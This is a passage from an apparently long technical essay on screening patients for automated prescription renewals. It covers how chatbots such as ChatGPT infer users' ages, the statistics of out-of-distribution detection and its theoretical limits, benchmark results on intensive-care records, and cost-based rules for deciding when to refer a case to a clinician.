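A missing laboratory value would block renewal of the three drugs in the first row. That is right when the danger is a serious bleed, and it is stricter than option B, which lets a patient decline to share any record. The chlorthalidone rule is looser and doesn't make clear whether the blood tests must come before the first refill.

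The rules also have gaps. Ticagrelor, which like clopidogrel stops platelets from clumping, is on the list but has no rule of its own. Furosemide, spironolactone and hydrochlorothiazide, which are diuretics like chlorthalidone, have none either, and neither does Joan's lisinopril. The office wrote the rules in response to public comments from members of the state's pharmacy and medical boards, which may explain why they cover the drugs people had complained about but omit some similar ones.

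### What changed after the memo

Utah adopted at least part of this. An undated slide deck from the State of Utah lists "Improved EHR and continuity of care requirements" among the enhancements to Doctronic's pilot, along with the removal of one drug (probably flecainide) and a clarified process for "certain drugs".

The slides don't list the other drugs or the terms of the EHR requirement. The requirement could be option B as written, with a recommendation that patients can decline, or something stricter.

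Patients' answers will matter more in the second phase, when Doctronic can send a renewal to the pharmacy before a physician looks at it. A record that contradicts the patient will then be useful only if the software checks it before sending the renewal.

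## Inferring age instead of asking for it

When a service has no record to check a user's answer against, it can sometimes estimate the fact from the user's behaviour. AI chatbots now do this for age on a very large scale. OpenAI's ChatGPT gives users under 18 a more restricted service. If OpenAI only asked for a date of birth, a teenager could get the adult version by entering an earlier year, so since January 2026 it has also predicted users' ages from how they use their accounts.

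Asking users for their age is called *self-declaration*, and predicting it is called *age inference* or *age prediction*. *Age assurance* is the general term for establishing someone's age by any method, including identity documents and face scans.

### How many children claim to be adults

Most of the evidence on false ages comes from social media. Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, reported in *A third of children have false social media age of 18+* (2022) that about a third of 8- to 17-year-olds with a social media profile had an adult age on it. BBC News' *A third of children have adult social media accounts* put the figure at 32% and reported that 47% of those aged 8 to 15 had a profile age of at least 16.

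Biometric Update reports that the share of 8- to 17-year-olds with an adult profile had fallen to 22% by August 2024. Part of that fall may come from new survey questions, which since 2023 have accounted for children who later changed the age on their profile. Ofcom describes the survey as an estimate of the minimum number of children whose profiles overstate their age.

Some of these children never claimed to be adults. Ofcom gives the example of Adam, who is eight and says he is 13 so that he can join a platform. Five years later he is 13 but his profile age is 18, so he can see adult content even though he may never have been asked whether he is an adult.

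BBC News opened accounts on several major platforms with an adult age for *'It's so easy to lie'*, and was not asked for proof. An official at the regulator Ofcom told the broadcaster that self-declaration was "clearly completely insufficient". Britain's Online Safety Act requires some services to use "highly effective" age assurance, and Ofcom's formal position is that self-declaration does not meet that standard. Methods that Ofcom says could meet it include photo identification, facial age estimation, credit card checks and bank data. Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, takes the same view of tick-boxes in a joint statement with Ofcom, summarised in Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO and Ofcom*.

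Eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, mainly over its safety claims. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), they also allege that the company used children's data without taking appropriate steps to find out whether users were children.

### Age prediction at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists four signals: account age, the times of day when someone is active, patterns of use over time, and the user's stated age. The company's help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics the user discusses. OpenAI doesn't explain how it weights each signal. A three-week-old account that is inactive during school hours and used mostly for algebra questions might look like a teenager's, but it could also belong to a maths teacher.

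OpenAI puts anyone who states an age between 13 and 17 straight into the restricted version of ChatGPT, called ChatGPT for Teens since August 2026. It does the same with anyone its model estimates to be under 18, whatever date of birth they gave. When OpenAI isn't confident about a user's age or has incomplete information, it defaults to the restricted version. Predictions can change, so an adult may lose access to the full version after months of using it.

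The account still works in the restricted version, which reduces graphic violence, sexual or violent role play, dangerous viral challenges and content that promotes extreme dieting. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), it also includes study tools and can warn a linked parent about certain serious risks.

An adult the model has misclassified can appeal through Persona, an identity-verification company. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government identity document, or both. Persona then gives OpenAI a date of birth or an estimated age, and OpenAI stops running age predictions on that account.

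Putting a teenager in the teen version helps only if that version works. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) describes tests by the advocacy group Common Sense Media on accounts linked to a parent. Testers posing as teenagers discussed self-harm or hiding an eating disorder for up to an hour without triggering a parental alert, though other safeguards worked.

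OpenAI concedes on its help page that age prediction "is not perfect" but gives no error rate. The only public figure comes from a Wall Street Journal report, summarised in Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. At one point, the system was classifying minors as adults about 12% of the time. OpenAI replied that its algorithm performed to industry standards and that no such system would ever be completely foolproof. About 100 million under-18s use ChatGPT each week, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, so a 12% error rate would mean roughly 12 million minors treated as adults.

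The 12% is hard to judge because OpenAI has not published what share of adults are wrongly restricted, and a system could miss no minors at all by putting every user in the teen version.

### Character.AI and four social networks

Character.AI, a service for chatting with AI characters, used age inference to enforce a stricter rule. In October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s by 25 November (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). Its model inferred age from the kinds of characters people chose, their activity on the site and data from third parties, according to a summary of The Verge's *Character.AI is banning minors from AI character chats*.

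Until the ban, Character.AI moved flagged users to a teen version with a daily time limit. Adults could appeal through Persona, which asked for a selfie and then, if necessary, an identity document. PiunikaWeb (2025) reported that in November 2025 the checks applied only to accounts in the United States. Character.AI seems not to have published an error rate either, though its mistakes were more serious for adults than OpenAI's are, because a wrongly flagged adult lost the main thing the service was for rather than just some content.

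The best outside check on age inference is in Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026). Ofcom looked at four unnamed social media services that ask users their age and then run their own inference models. It asked each service how many users it was applying child protections to, and compared the answers with Ofcom's own estimates of how many children used the service. Some services' figures were consistently lower, and Ofcom concluded that these services may have failed to detect a significant proportion of their child users.

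The comparison is imperfect because Ofcom's estimates include people who weren't logged in, while the services mostly counted accounts. But it uses an outside estimate of how many children there are, which a company can't get from its own count of detected children. Ofcom's findings on dating apps show why an outside estimate matters. Among users who had completed an age check, four dating services later identified fewer than 0.04% as under 18. Yet 12% of online 15- to 17-year-olds visited at least one of the three biggest dating apps in December 2025, the same share as before the new child-safety duties took effect. The samples were small (193 and 118 teenagers), and a visit doesn't prove that the teenager got in. Still, the detection figure could be low because the services rarely notice the children who do.

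Inference also takes time, because the model needs some user activity first. Ofcom therefore expects services to protect everyone they haven't yet identified as an adult, including new users who say they are over 18. The delay is a bigger problem when a rule bars children altogether. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), the British government plans to ban under-16s from some social media from spring 2027, and Ofcom thinks current inference systems are unlikely to support such a ban at the point of entry.

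The ICO accepts age inference as a supplement to a robust age check. A service may use it to find under-13s who got past the check, if it can show that the method is effective and proportionate, but not to make up for a weak or missing check.

### Errors per million users

Suppose a chatbot has a million users and 10% of them are minors. In the first row of the table, the company relies on stated ages, and 22% of minors claim to be adults, as in Ofcom's 2024 survey. The second row uses the reported 12% miss rate and an invented figure of 5% for adults wrongly restricted. The third row shows a hypothetical, more cautious setting of the same model, which misses 4% of minors and restricts 12% of adults. The leak share is the proportion of people in the adult version who are minors.

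| Method | Minors missed | Adults wrongly restricted | Leak share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated age only | 22,000 | 0 | 2.4% |
| Inference | 12,000 | 45,000 | 1.4% |
| Inference, cautious setting | 4,000 | 108,000 | 0.5% |

On these numbers, inference roughly halves the number of minors who get the adult version. It may do much better, because the 12% may refer only to minors who claim to be adults, not to all minors. In that case, OpenAI's system would miss 12% of the 22,000 who lie, or 2,640, because the others have already put themselves in the teen version.

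The cautious setting puts another 8,000 minors and another 63,000 adults in the teen version, about eight adults for each minor. More than half of the people in that version would then be adults. That may be acceptable for a chatbot, since those adults can still use it for most things and can appeal. The same default would be harder to defend for prescriptions, where a wrongly refused patient could run out of tablets.

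Appeals restore access to the adult version for some adults, but also for some minors. If 60% of the 45,000 wrongly restricted adults verify their age, 18,000 remain restricted. If 2% of the 88,000 minors in the teen version pass the check with an adult's face or document, another 1,760 get the adult version.

### Privacy, appeals and uneven errors

TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that adults placed in the teen version have complained that they must give up privacy to get out of it. OpenAI acknowledges that asking for identity documents is "a privacy compromise for adults" but considers it worthwhile to protect teenagers. OpenAI never receives the selfie or document, and Persona deletes them within seven days. Discord, a chat platform that met similar objections, promises in its *Age Assurance Update FAQ* to name its verification companies and to work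 only with those whose facial age estimation runs entirely on the user's device.

These replies address only the documents, but the prediction itself uses people's chat topics and hours of activity. Users who don't want OpenAI to predict their age can verify it with Persona, if that option is available to them, or email an objection. So the main way to avoid being profiled is to give another company an image of one's face or an identity document. By contrast, the social media services in Ofcom's report argue that inference is the more private and proportionate choice. They have a point, because with inference most adults never have to show a document.

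OpenAI says wrongly restricted adults will always have a "fast, simple way" to confirm their age. Little is known about how well such appeals work across the industry. Ofcom asked 32 services about appeals, and only six supplied figures on how many they had upheld. Some services only let users repeat the check they had failed, which is little help to someone whose age the software keeps estimating wrongly from their face.

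Errors may also affect some groups more than others. An adult student could easily be online at the same hours as a teenager and discuss the same topics, and facial estimation is bound to be least certain for people close to 18. Ofcom wants services to use a "challenge age", like shops that ask anyone who looks under 25 for identification. If the challenge age is 25 and the software estimates that a user is 21, the user must take a second check. This stops more 17-year-olds who look older, but young adults have to take nearly all the extra checks.

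Accuracy could differ by ethnicity, sex or disability too. Ofcom found that services had tested their methods on different demographic groups and in some cases retrained a model after finding disparities. Persona advertises that its selfie models minimise demographic differences, but that is a vendor's claim about its own product. OpenAI publishes no error rates, either overall or by demographic group.

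### Why this works less well for illness

Age affects much of what people do online, including when they are active, what they study and which characters they talk to. No single clue is reliable, but a model can combine thousands of them over several months. Early kidney disease probably changes none of these behaviors. Joan would ask the same questions at the same hours with or without it, so a detector couldn't infer it from her activity.

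Some health conditions may affect how a person uses a chatbot. Someone with mania could send long messages at four in the morning, and a pregnant woman may ask about morning sickness. But a renewal service that talks to a patient for a few minutes every 90 days would record very little of this behaviour. It would need data from elsewhere, and many patients would probably object to a pharmacy service reading their other conversations.

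A company can also check its predictions about age more easily than a renewal service could check its predictions about a patient's kidneys. Users who verify their age supply the right answer, although they are unrepresentative because many verify only after the model has flagged them. The renewal service would learn whether it was right only if somebody ordered a blood test, and doctors tend to test people they already have reason to worry about.

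Appeals also work differently. A 30-year-old whom ChatGPT misclassifies as a teenager knows the system is wrong and can prove it with a selfie. Joan may not know whether she has kidney disease, so she can't correct a wrong prediction, positive or negative, until she has the test.

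## Out-of-distribution detection

OpenAI can learn from examples how teenagers' behaviour differs from adults', but a renewal service has many forms from eligible patients and few confirmed examples of ineligible ones. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection looks well suited to this situation because the developer only has to describe what eligible patients' forms look like, and the software flags any form that looks too different.

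Most methods use a formula to turn each form into a single number, the score, and the service flags forms whose score is on the wrong side of a threshold. The methods differ mainly in the formula.

### Four scores

Many detectors reuse a classifier that the developer built for another purpose. For example, a service might have a neural network that sorts requests into "approve", "ask a pharmacist" and "refer to a doctor". For each form x, the network produces one raw number per category, called a logit. The softmax function converts the logits f₁(x), f₂(x) and so on into positive numbers that add up to 1:

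**pᵢ(x) = exp(fᵢ(x)) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x))**

The *maximum softmax probability* is the largest of these numbers. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed it as a simple OOD score because it tends to be lower for inputs unlike the network's training data. To set the threshold, the developer scores a fresh batch of eligible patients' forms and picks a value that most of the scores exceed, for example 95% of them. The service flags any form that scores below that value.

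This score takes almost no extra computation, but networks can give high confidence to meaningless inputs. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a network that classifies handwritten digits, its average confidence in the predicted digit was 91%.

Part of the trouble is that softmax depends only on the differences between logits. With two categories, logits of 8 and 4 give a maximum probability of 98.2%, and so do logits of 4 and 0, although the network responded much more strongly to the first form. The *energy score* of Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, keeps that information:

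**E(x) = −T log Σᵢ exp(fᵢ(x)/T)**

With the constant T set to 1, the two forms have energies of −8.02 and −4.02. Lower energy means a form is more like the training data, so the service flags forms *above* a threshold, which the developer again sets from eligible patients' forms. Liu and colleagues compared the two scores on a standard set of small photographs, with thresholds that let 95% of the ordinary images through. Maximum softmax probability missed 51% of the foreign images on average, while energy missed 33%. Both scores are still common baselines, including in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), which tests detectors on plant diseases.

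The *Mahalanobis distance* measures how far a form is from typical ones, taking into account which answers tend to go together. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, apply it inside a neural network. They take the features h(x), a list of numbers that the network computes just before its final step. From the training data they calculate the average features of each category and a matrix V, which records how the features vary together. If μ is the average for the nearest category, the score is

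**M(x) = −(h(x) − μ)ᵀ V⁻¹ (h(x) − μ)**

The score is zero at the centre of a category and becomes more negative farther away. The service flags forms that score below a threshold, which the developer can set in the same way as before.

The formula also works on raw measurements. Height and weight tend to rise together, with a correlation of perhaps 0.6. At that correlation, a patient who is 1.5 standard deviations above average in both height and weight gets a score of −2.8. A patient who is just as tall but 1.5 standard deviations below average in weight gets −11.3. Each measurement is unremarkable by itself, but the second combination is much rarer.

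A *conformal p-value* can be built on any of these scores and gives the threshold a clearer meaning. The developer sets aside n forms from eligible patients, the calibration set, and arranges the score so that low values are unusual. For a new form x, Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, calculate

**u(x) = (1 + number of calibration forms scoring no higher than x) / (n + 1)**

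If nine of 999 calibration forms score as low as the new one, u is 10/1,000, or 1%. A service that flags every form with u at or below 5% will flag at most 5% of eligible patients on average, even if the underlying score is crude.

*ConfHit* (2026) notes that this guarantee requires the calibration cases and the new case to be *exchangeable*, which means that their order carries no information. If the service opens to older patients after the developer has collected the calibration forms, the 5% figure may no longer hold. The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets, and Bates and colleagues warn that a company with an unlucky set may do systematically worse.

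For all four scores, the usual threshold is set using only eligible patients' forms, so it controls *c*, the fraction of eligible applicants the gate admits, but not *s*, the fraction of ineligible applicants it stops. A detector can meet its target of rejecting 5% of eligible applicants and still admit every ineligible one.

### Measuring a detector with AUROC

Researchers usually compare detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of ineligible users flagged against the share of eligible users flagged at every threshold. The area under it is the chance that the detector rates a randomly chosen ineligible user as more unusual than a randomly chosen eligible one, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 50% and a perfect detector scores 100%. Below 50%, the detector tends to rate eligible users as more unusual than ineligible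 ones. The c-statistic for the hip-fracture model is the same measure on a scale from 0 to 1.

AUROC can be calculated without choosing a threshold, but a real service must choose one. AUROC also doesn't depend on how common ineligible users are. If 10 of 1,000 applicants are ineligible, a detector that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the others will flag eight ineligible people and about 50 eligible ones. If 500 were ineligible, it would flag 400 ineligible people and 25 eligible ones, and its AUROC would be the same.

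If a clinician has to read every flagged form, a company may want to limit the share of flags that are wrong. Bates and colleagues prove that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard statistical method, can do this on average with conformal p-values. It ranks the p-values from the lowest and requires lower ones when few forms look suspicious. To keep wrong flags to 10% of all flags in a batch of 1,000 forms, the procedure can flag ten forms only if the tenth lowest p-value is 0.1% or less. With 999 calibration forms, no p-value can be lower than 0.1%, so the procedure would flag either no forms or at least ten.

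### The most that any detector can achieve

For a detector, *s* is the true-positive rate and 1 − *c* is the false-positive rate. A random rule flags both groups equally often, so the difference between the two rates measures how much better the detector is than chance.

Let a(x) be the share of ineligible applicants who submit form x, and b(x) the share of eligible applicants who submit the same form. Whatever formula it uses, a detector with a fixed threshold amounts to a list F of forms that it flags. Adding up the shares over that list gives *s* for the ineligible group and 1 − *c* for the eligible group, so

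**s − (1 − c) = Σ [a(x) − b(x)], summed over the forms in F**

The best possible list contains exactly the forms that are more common among ineligible people, where a(x) is greater than b(x). Leaving one of them out would reduce the total, and adding any other form could not increase it. The total for this best list is the *total variation distance* (TV) between the two groups' answers, which also equals half the sum of |a(x) − b(x)| over all possible forms. Therefore

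**s − (1 − c) ≤ TV**

This limit also applies to a detector that flags some forms at random, because its result is an average over several lists. It applies even if the developer knows a(x) and b(x) exactly, so more training data or a larger model can't remove it. Anything the service records besides the answers, such as typing speed, counts as part of x. *On the Privacy Properties of GAN-generated Samples* (2022) uses the same inequality to limit what a privacy attack can achieve.

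Joan and her neighbour are the extreme case because they submit identical forms. If all ineligible people were like Joan and all eligible people were like her neighbour, the total variation distance between the two groups' forms would be zero, and every detector would do only as well as a coin toss.

Some ineligible people will disclose information that shows they are ineligible. If 13% of applicants with kidney disease know about it and report it, and the rest answer like healthy patients, the total variation distance (TV) between the two groups' answers is 13%. A gate that admits 95% of eligible patients could then stop at most 18% of the ineligible ones. Most of the people it stopped would be those who reported their disease, and a simple rule could stop them without an OOD score.

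The next example is less clear-cut, because some eligible people also give suspicious answers. The percentages are invented.

| What the form contains | Ineligible applicants | Eligible applicants | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports kidney disease | 20% | 1% | +19 |
| Reports unusual tiredness but no kidney disease | 15% | 9% | +6 |
| Reports nothing new | 65% | 90% | −25 |

The total variation distance between the forms of ineligible and eligible applicants is 19 + 6 = 25 percentage points. The best list flags the first two kinds of form, which stops 35% of ineligible applicants and 10% of eligible ones. If 10% of applicants are ineligible, they make up 7.4% of those who get through, compared with 10% when there is no gate.

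To stop 80% of ineligible applicants, a developer would have to flag many forms that contain nothing new. The inequality implies that the developer would also flag at least 55% of eligible applicants. In this example the actual figure is about 72%, because the developer can catch more ineligible people only by choosing at random among identical forms.

AUROC has a limit of its own. According to *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023), the best possible detector has an AUROC of

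**½ + TV − TV²/2**

When the total variation distance (TV) between two groups is 25%, the AUROC can be at most 72%. Some pairs of groups don't reach this limit. For the three kinds of form in the table, the best AUROC is about 63%.

### Tests on hospital records

Hospital records contain far more information than a renewal form, so a detector should have a better chance of recognizing patients unlike those it was trained on. Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà tested this in *Trust Issues* (2020), using data from intensive-care patients. They trained models to predict death in hospital from the first 48 hours of data, leaving out certain groups such as newborns, emergency admissions, and people with acute kidney failure or high blood pressure with complications. They then checked whether the models were less certain about the missing groups.

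Newborns were the only group that the models flagged as different. The models were barely better than chance at flagging emergency admissions, even though their predictions of death were worse for these patients, with an AUROC of 71–74% compared with about 85% for most models in general. A hospital would have received worse predictions for emergency patients without any warning.

The kidney-failure group is the most relevant to Joan. Each patient had 588 data items, but they all came from 14 measurements, such as blood pressure, heart rate and blood sugar. Creatinine was not one of the 14, so a large number of data items doesn't guarantee that the important one is included.

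In *Unmasking the Chameleons*, Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná (2023) ran a larger comparison of 24 detectors on two intensive-care databases, eICU (54,826 patients from many US hospitals) and MIMIC-IV (18,180 patients). In the "far" tests, they trained on one database and treated patients from the other as outsiders. In the "near" tests, they split a single database, for instance by training on patients over 70 and treating younger ones as outsiders.

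The table gives AUROC. The last three columns use the same simple neural network, while the second column shows the best result from any detector and network.

| Training patients and outsiders | Best result | Maximum softmax probability | Energy | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eICU; outsiders from MIMIC-IV | 100% | 51% | 51% | 84% |
| MIMIC-IV; outsiders from eICU | 99.8% | 13% | 14% | 99% |
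| eICU, white patients; other ethnic groups | 61% | 47% | 47% | 57% |
| eICU, over 70; younger patients | 52% | 46% | 46% | 52% |
| MIMIC-IV, heart unit; other units | 80% | 66% | 66% | 68% |
| MIMIC-IV, over 70; younger patients | 57% | 52% | 52% | 54% |

The best detectors almost perfectly separated one database from the other. This helps a company tell whether its software is running on data from an unfamiliar hospital, but the detector may be picking up differences in how hospitals record data, which have little to do with the patient's health. The age tests are closer to the eligibility problem, and even the best results on those were near chance. A service with an age limit would do much better to check the patient's age than to rely on one of these detectors.

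The 13% for maximum softmax probability is far worse than guessing, because the network was more confident about the foreign patients than about its own. Azizmalayeri and colleagues found that a transformer, a different kind of network, reduced this overconfidence and raised the figure to 66%, though it did not help with age. They also caution against assuming that results from intensive care apply to other medical records. Detection might be easier or harder with a questionnaire of a few tick-boxes, which provides less information.

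### Unusual is different from ineligible

Newer work suggests that the problem extends beyond medical data. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that the common scores don't measure whether an input comes from a different population. Maximum softmax probability and energy measure how strongly the network favours its known categories, while Mahalanobis distance measures how far the network's features are from those in training.

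Those questions can have different answers. Li and colleagues trained a network to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart and then showed it dogs. Its training had not required it to distinguish dogs from cats, so its features for the two animals overlapped heavily. Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs as out-of-distribution with an AUROC of 54%. Across 14 larger image models, logit-based scores missed more than 60% of out-of-distribution images on average when they accepted 95% of in-distribution images. If 10% of applicants were ineligible, a gate that missed 60% of them would reduce the leak share only to 6.6%.

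A renewal classifier could fail in the same way. If it learned to approve requests mainly by comparing the dose with the last prescription, an answer on the form about swollen ankles might not affect the result.

A more direct approach is to model eligible patients' forms and flag the rare ones, without using a classifier. Li and colleagues show that even a perfect model of this kind may be a poor detector. In their example, a measurement averages 0 among ordinary cases and 2 among outsiders, with the same spread in both groups. Flagging values far from 0 in either direction gives an AUROC of about 86%, while flagging only high values gives about 92%. The developer needs some information about the outsiders to know that only high values matter.

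This suggests giving the network examples of ineligible people. Renewal services can do that more easily than many other users of OOD detection, because they know which conditions disqualify a patient and could collect forms from people whose blood tests confirm kidney disease. Li and colleagues found that such training works only for outsiders that resemble the examples. A network trained with cups and skyscrapers as outsiders also flagged bottles and cans, but had trouble with hamsters and mice. A network given examples of patients with kidney disease might therefore miss those with bipolar disorder.

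Training a classifier on confirmed cases from both groups can also show why a detector fails. If the classifier can separate the groups on new forms, the forms contain information that the old score didn't use. If several good classifiers also fail, the forms probably don't contain enough information, and the service needs another source, such as a laboratory result. Apart from sampling error, a classifier's *s* − (1 − *c*) is a lower bound on TV, so a low value doesn't prove that TV is low.

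### What the theory of learning adds

The total-variation limit concerns what a detector could do with complete knowledge of both groups. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) studied the harder question of whether an algorithm can learn to detect outsiders when all its training examples come from insiders. They extended their answer in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024).

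Out-of-distribution detection can be defined as learnable if an algorithm's error approaches the best achievable error as it receives more examples, for every mixture of in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs in a given class of situations. Provably, no algorithm can meet this standard for all possible situations, because the two kinds of input may overlap. Some problems are unlearnable even without overlap. For ordinary fully connected neural networks, detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite.

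A questionnaire meets that last condition, since twenty yes-or-no questions have a finite number of possible sets of answers, about a million. The overlap condition is the one that fails, because Joan and her neighbour give the same answers.

Fang and colleagues also give conditions under which detection is learnable, and they offer theoretical support for methods such as maximum softmax probability and energy in suitable cases. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, are more optimistic. They point out that detection works reasonably well in practice, and show that several of the negative results become positive under a weaker definition of learning, which roughly lets the amount of data needed vary from case to case. So the theory doesn't rule out good detectors where the two groups look different, though neither definition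 helps when both groups submit the same form.

### Out-of-scope requests

Developers of chatbots and voice assistants use similar methods for a different problem, in which the user asks for something the system doesn't do. A renewal service faces both problems, and they can occur separately.

| | Asks to renew lisinopril | Asks for an opioid |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour with healthy kidneys | Request and person in scope | Request out of scope |
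| Joan | Person out of scope | Request and person out of scope |

A request detector tries to distinguish the two columns, which usually differ in wording, but it can't distinguish the two rows if both women type the same sentence.

CLINC150, a dataset from 2019, became a common test for detecting out-of-scope requests. It contains requests that belong to 150 supported tasks, such as checking a bank balance, and others that fit none of them. Hendrycks and Gimpel had earlier run a similar test on news stories and online discussions by leaving some subjects out of training. Using maximum softmax probability to detect the omitted subjects gave AUROCs of 92% and 95% on two sets of news stories, but only 75% on the discussions.

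Scores from a language model aren't automatically reliable either. Li and colleagues (2025) tested BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, which was right 96% of the time on familiar material. With the threshold set so that 95% of familiar sentence pairs would pass, the scores based on uncertainty missed over 95% of the examples from one unfamiliar collection and over 92% from another. A rule that passed 95% of all examples at random would have missed 95%. The test used sentence pairs rather than requests to an assistant, but it shows that a model can be accurate at its task while its uncertainty scores are poor at detecting unfamiliar material.

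A service built on a newer language model doesn't need such a score. The developer can describe the supported tasks in the model's instructions and have the model check whether each request fits. For renewals, the approved drug list should then stop most requests for opioids. It wouldn't stop Joan's request, because the service is meant to handle renewals of drugs like lisinopril.

### Unusual combinations and contradictory answers

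OOD scores are better at finding forms whose contents are unusual. A patient might give a height and weight that rarely occur together, or list a combination of medicines that nobody in the trial took. Flagging such a form is useful even if the patient meets every eligibility condition, because the system's measured accuracy may not apply to that patient.

Out-of-distribution detectors could possibly also catch mistyped numbers. Azizmalayeri and colleagues multiplied one value in each patient's record by 10, similar to the effect of a misplaced decimal point. The best detectors recognised the altered records with an AUROC of 84% on eICU and 78% on MIMIC-IV. When the value was multiplied by 1,000, the best AUROCs rose to about 92% and 87%. But the AUROC for the simple network's maximum softmax probability fell from 41% to 14% on eICU, because the network became more confident as the values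 became more extreme.

For known errors like these, a simple rule is usually better than an OOD score. If no patient should take 200 mg of lisinopril a day, the software can reject that dose without comparing it with thousands of other forms. Rules can also catch contradictions, such as when a patient asks to renew a blood pressure tablet but says she takes no medicines, or enters a diagnosis date later than her first prescription. An OOD score is more useful for odd combinations that nobody thought to write a rule for.

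Either kind of flag is only a reason to look more closely, since a contradiction doesn't show which answer is wrong.

### Drift across many users

Small differences that provide little evidence about one person can become clear across thousands of people. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* argues that if human and machine text differ even slightly, a detector can tell them apart more reliably as it collects more independent samples from the same source. A renewal service can use the same principle to detect *population drift*, a gradual change in who is applying.

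In the earlier three-row example, 20% of ineligible applicants and 1% of eligible ones report kidney disease. If 10% of applicants are ineligible, about 145 of every 5,000 forms will list it. If the ineligible share doubles to 20%, the expected number rises to 240. Random variation would usually move the count by a dozen or so, so a rise of 95 would be easy to detect.

Extra forms from one patient don't help in the same way. Joan could renew four times a year and give the same honest but mistaken answer each time, because the reason for her mistake hasn't changed.

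A company that monitors drift with conformal p-values can get too many false alarms if it pools them with Fisher's combination test, a standard method. The test assumes that the p-values are independent, but conformal p-values all depend on the same calibration forms. Bates and colleagues show that when there are three times as many new forms as calibration forms, a test designed to give a false alarm 5% of the time gives one about 20% of the time in large samples. An adjusted cut-off corrects this.

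The company also has to find out what caused an alarm. More reports of kidney disease could mean that less healthy people have started to apply, or that the company has improved the wording of its question. The company could investigate by comparing the periods before and after the change, or by checking whether one age group or advertising campaign accounts for the rise.

If the question hasn't changed and ineligible people still disclose at about the same rate, the company can infer from the extra disclosures that there are probably also more ineligible applicants who report nothing new. In the same example, their number doubles from 325 to 650 per 5,000, though the detector can't pick them out. If the newcomers all answer like Joan's healthy neighbour, the forms will show no change, however many the company collects.

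## Abstaining, asking again and handing over

When a renewal service receives an unusual form or an interaction alert, it must either renew the prescription anyway, ask the patient for more information, or refer the case to a clinician. The best choice depends on how likely the patient is to be ineligible and how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

### When to refer

Engineers use the term *reject option* for the choice not to decide. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, derived the best rule for pattern-recognition systems that have this option. Roughly, the system should decline when even its most likely answer isn't likely enough. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* also credits Chow with the version that minimises expected loss.

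For a renewal, let *q* be the probability that the patient is ineligible, *a* the cost of a needless referral and *b* the cost of a wrongful approval. Approving is a mistake only if the patient is ineligible, so its expected cost is bq. Referring is a mistake only if the patient is eligible, so its expected cost is a(1 − q). The service should refer when bq is greater than a(1 − q), which means when

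**q > a / (a + b)**

If a wrongful approval is 50 times as bad as a needless referral, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. At q = 3%, the expected harm, measured in needless referrals, is 1.5 from approving and 0.97 from referring, so the service should refer. At q = 1%, the figures are 0.5 and 0.99, so it should approve.

The 50 is a value judgement about harm and should differ between drugs. For a hay fever tablet, a wrongful approval might be only five times as bad, which puts the threshold at 17%. For a drug that can cause a fatal bleed, 500 times might be more reasonable, which lowers the threshold to 0.2%.

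### A contraindication that nobody mentions

The rule is only as good as the estimate of *q*. Suppose 30 of 1,000 applicants have a contraindication, and the service refers the 18 who disclose it. The other 12 submit the same form as the 970 eligible applicants, so each of these 982 people has a 12/982, or 1.2%, chance of being ineligible. That is below the threshold, so the service approves all 12 ineligible applicants along with the eligible ones.

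The calculation is correct, because 12 wrongful approvals count as much as 600 needless referrals, and referring everyone with that form would cause 970 of them. But the rule can't distinguish those 12 cases from the others with the same form, because abstention depends on the same evidence as approval.

Kidney disease is common enough to cause the opposite problem. If it made patients ineligible, and only the 13% of people with the disease who know they have it disclosed it, a patient of Joan's age with high blood pressure who answered "no" would still have about a 36% chance of having it. The rule would refer Joan, her healthy neighbour and every other applicant like them. Approving them all would make sense only if a wrongful approval were less than 1.8 times as bad as a needless referral. That may be true of mild kidney disease, which often wouldn't change the prescription, but the company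 should make that judgement openly.

A language model may not make this calculation at all. *When Absence Is Evidence* (2026) tested whether three models could distinguish a justified "no" from an unknown. If kidney disease is missing from a list of diagnoses, for example, a "no" is justified only if the list is complete. With a simple prompt, all three models tended to answer "no" when the evidence was incomplete. Explicit rules improved their accuracy, but they still did not make the distinction reliably.

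Dalitz points out in *kNN Confidence and Rejection* that Chow assumed all the probabilities were known in advance. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off between errors and referrals when the probabilities are estimated, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. A renewal service might similarly need different thresholds for groups for which its estimates are systematically too low.

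### The risk–coverage curve

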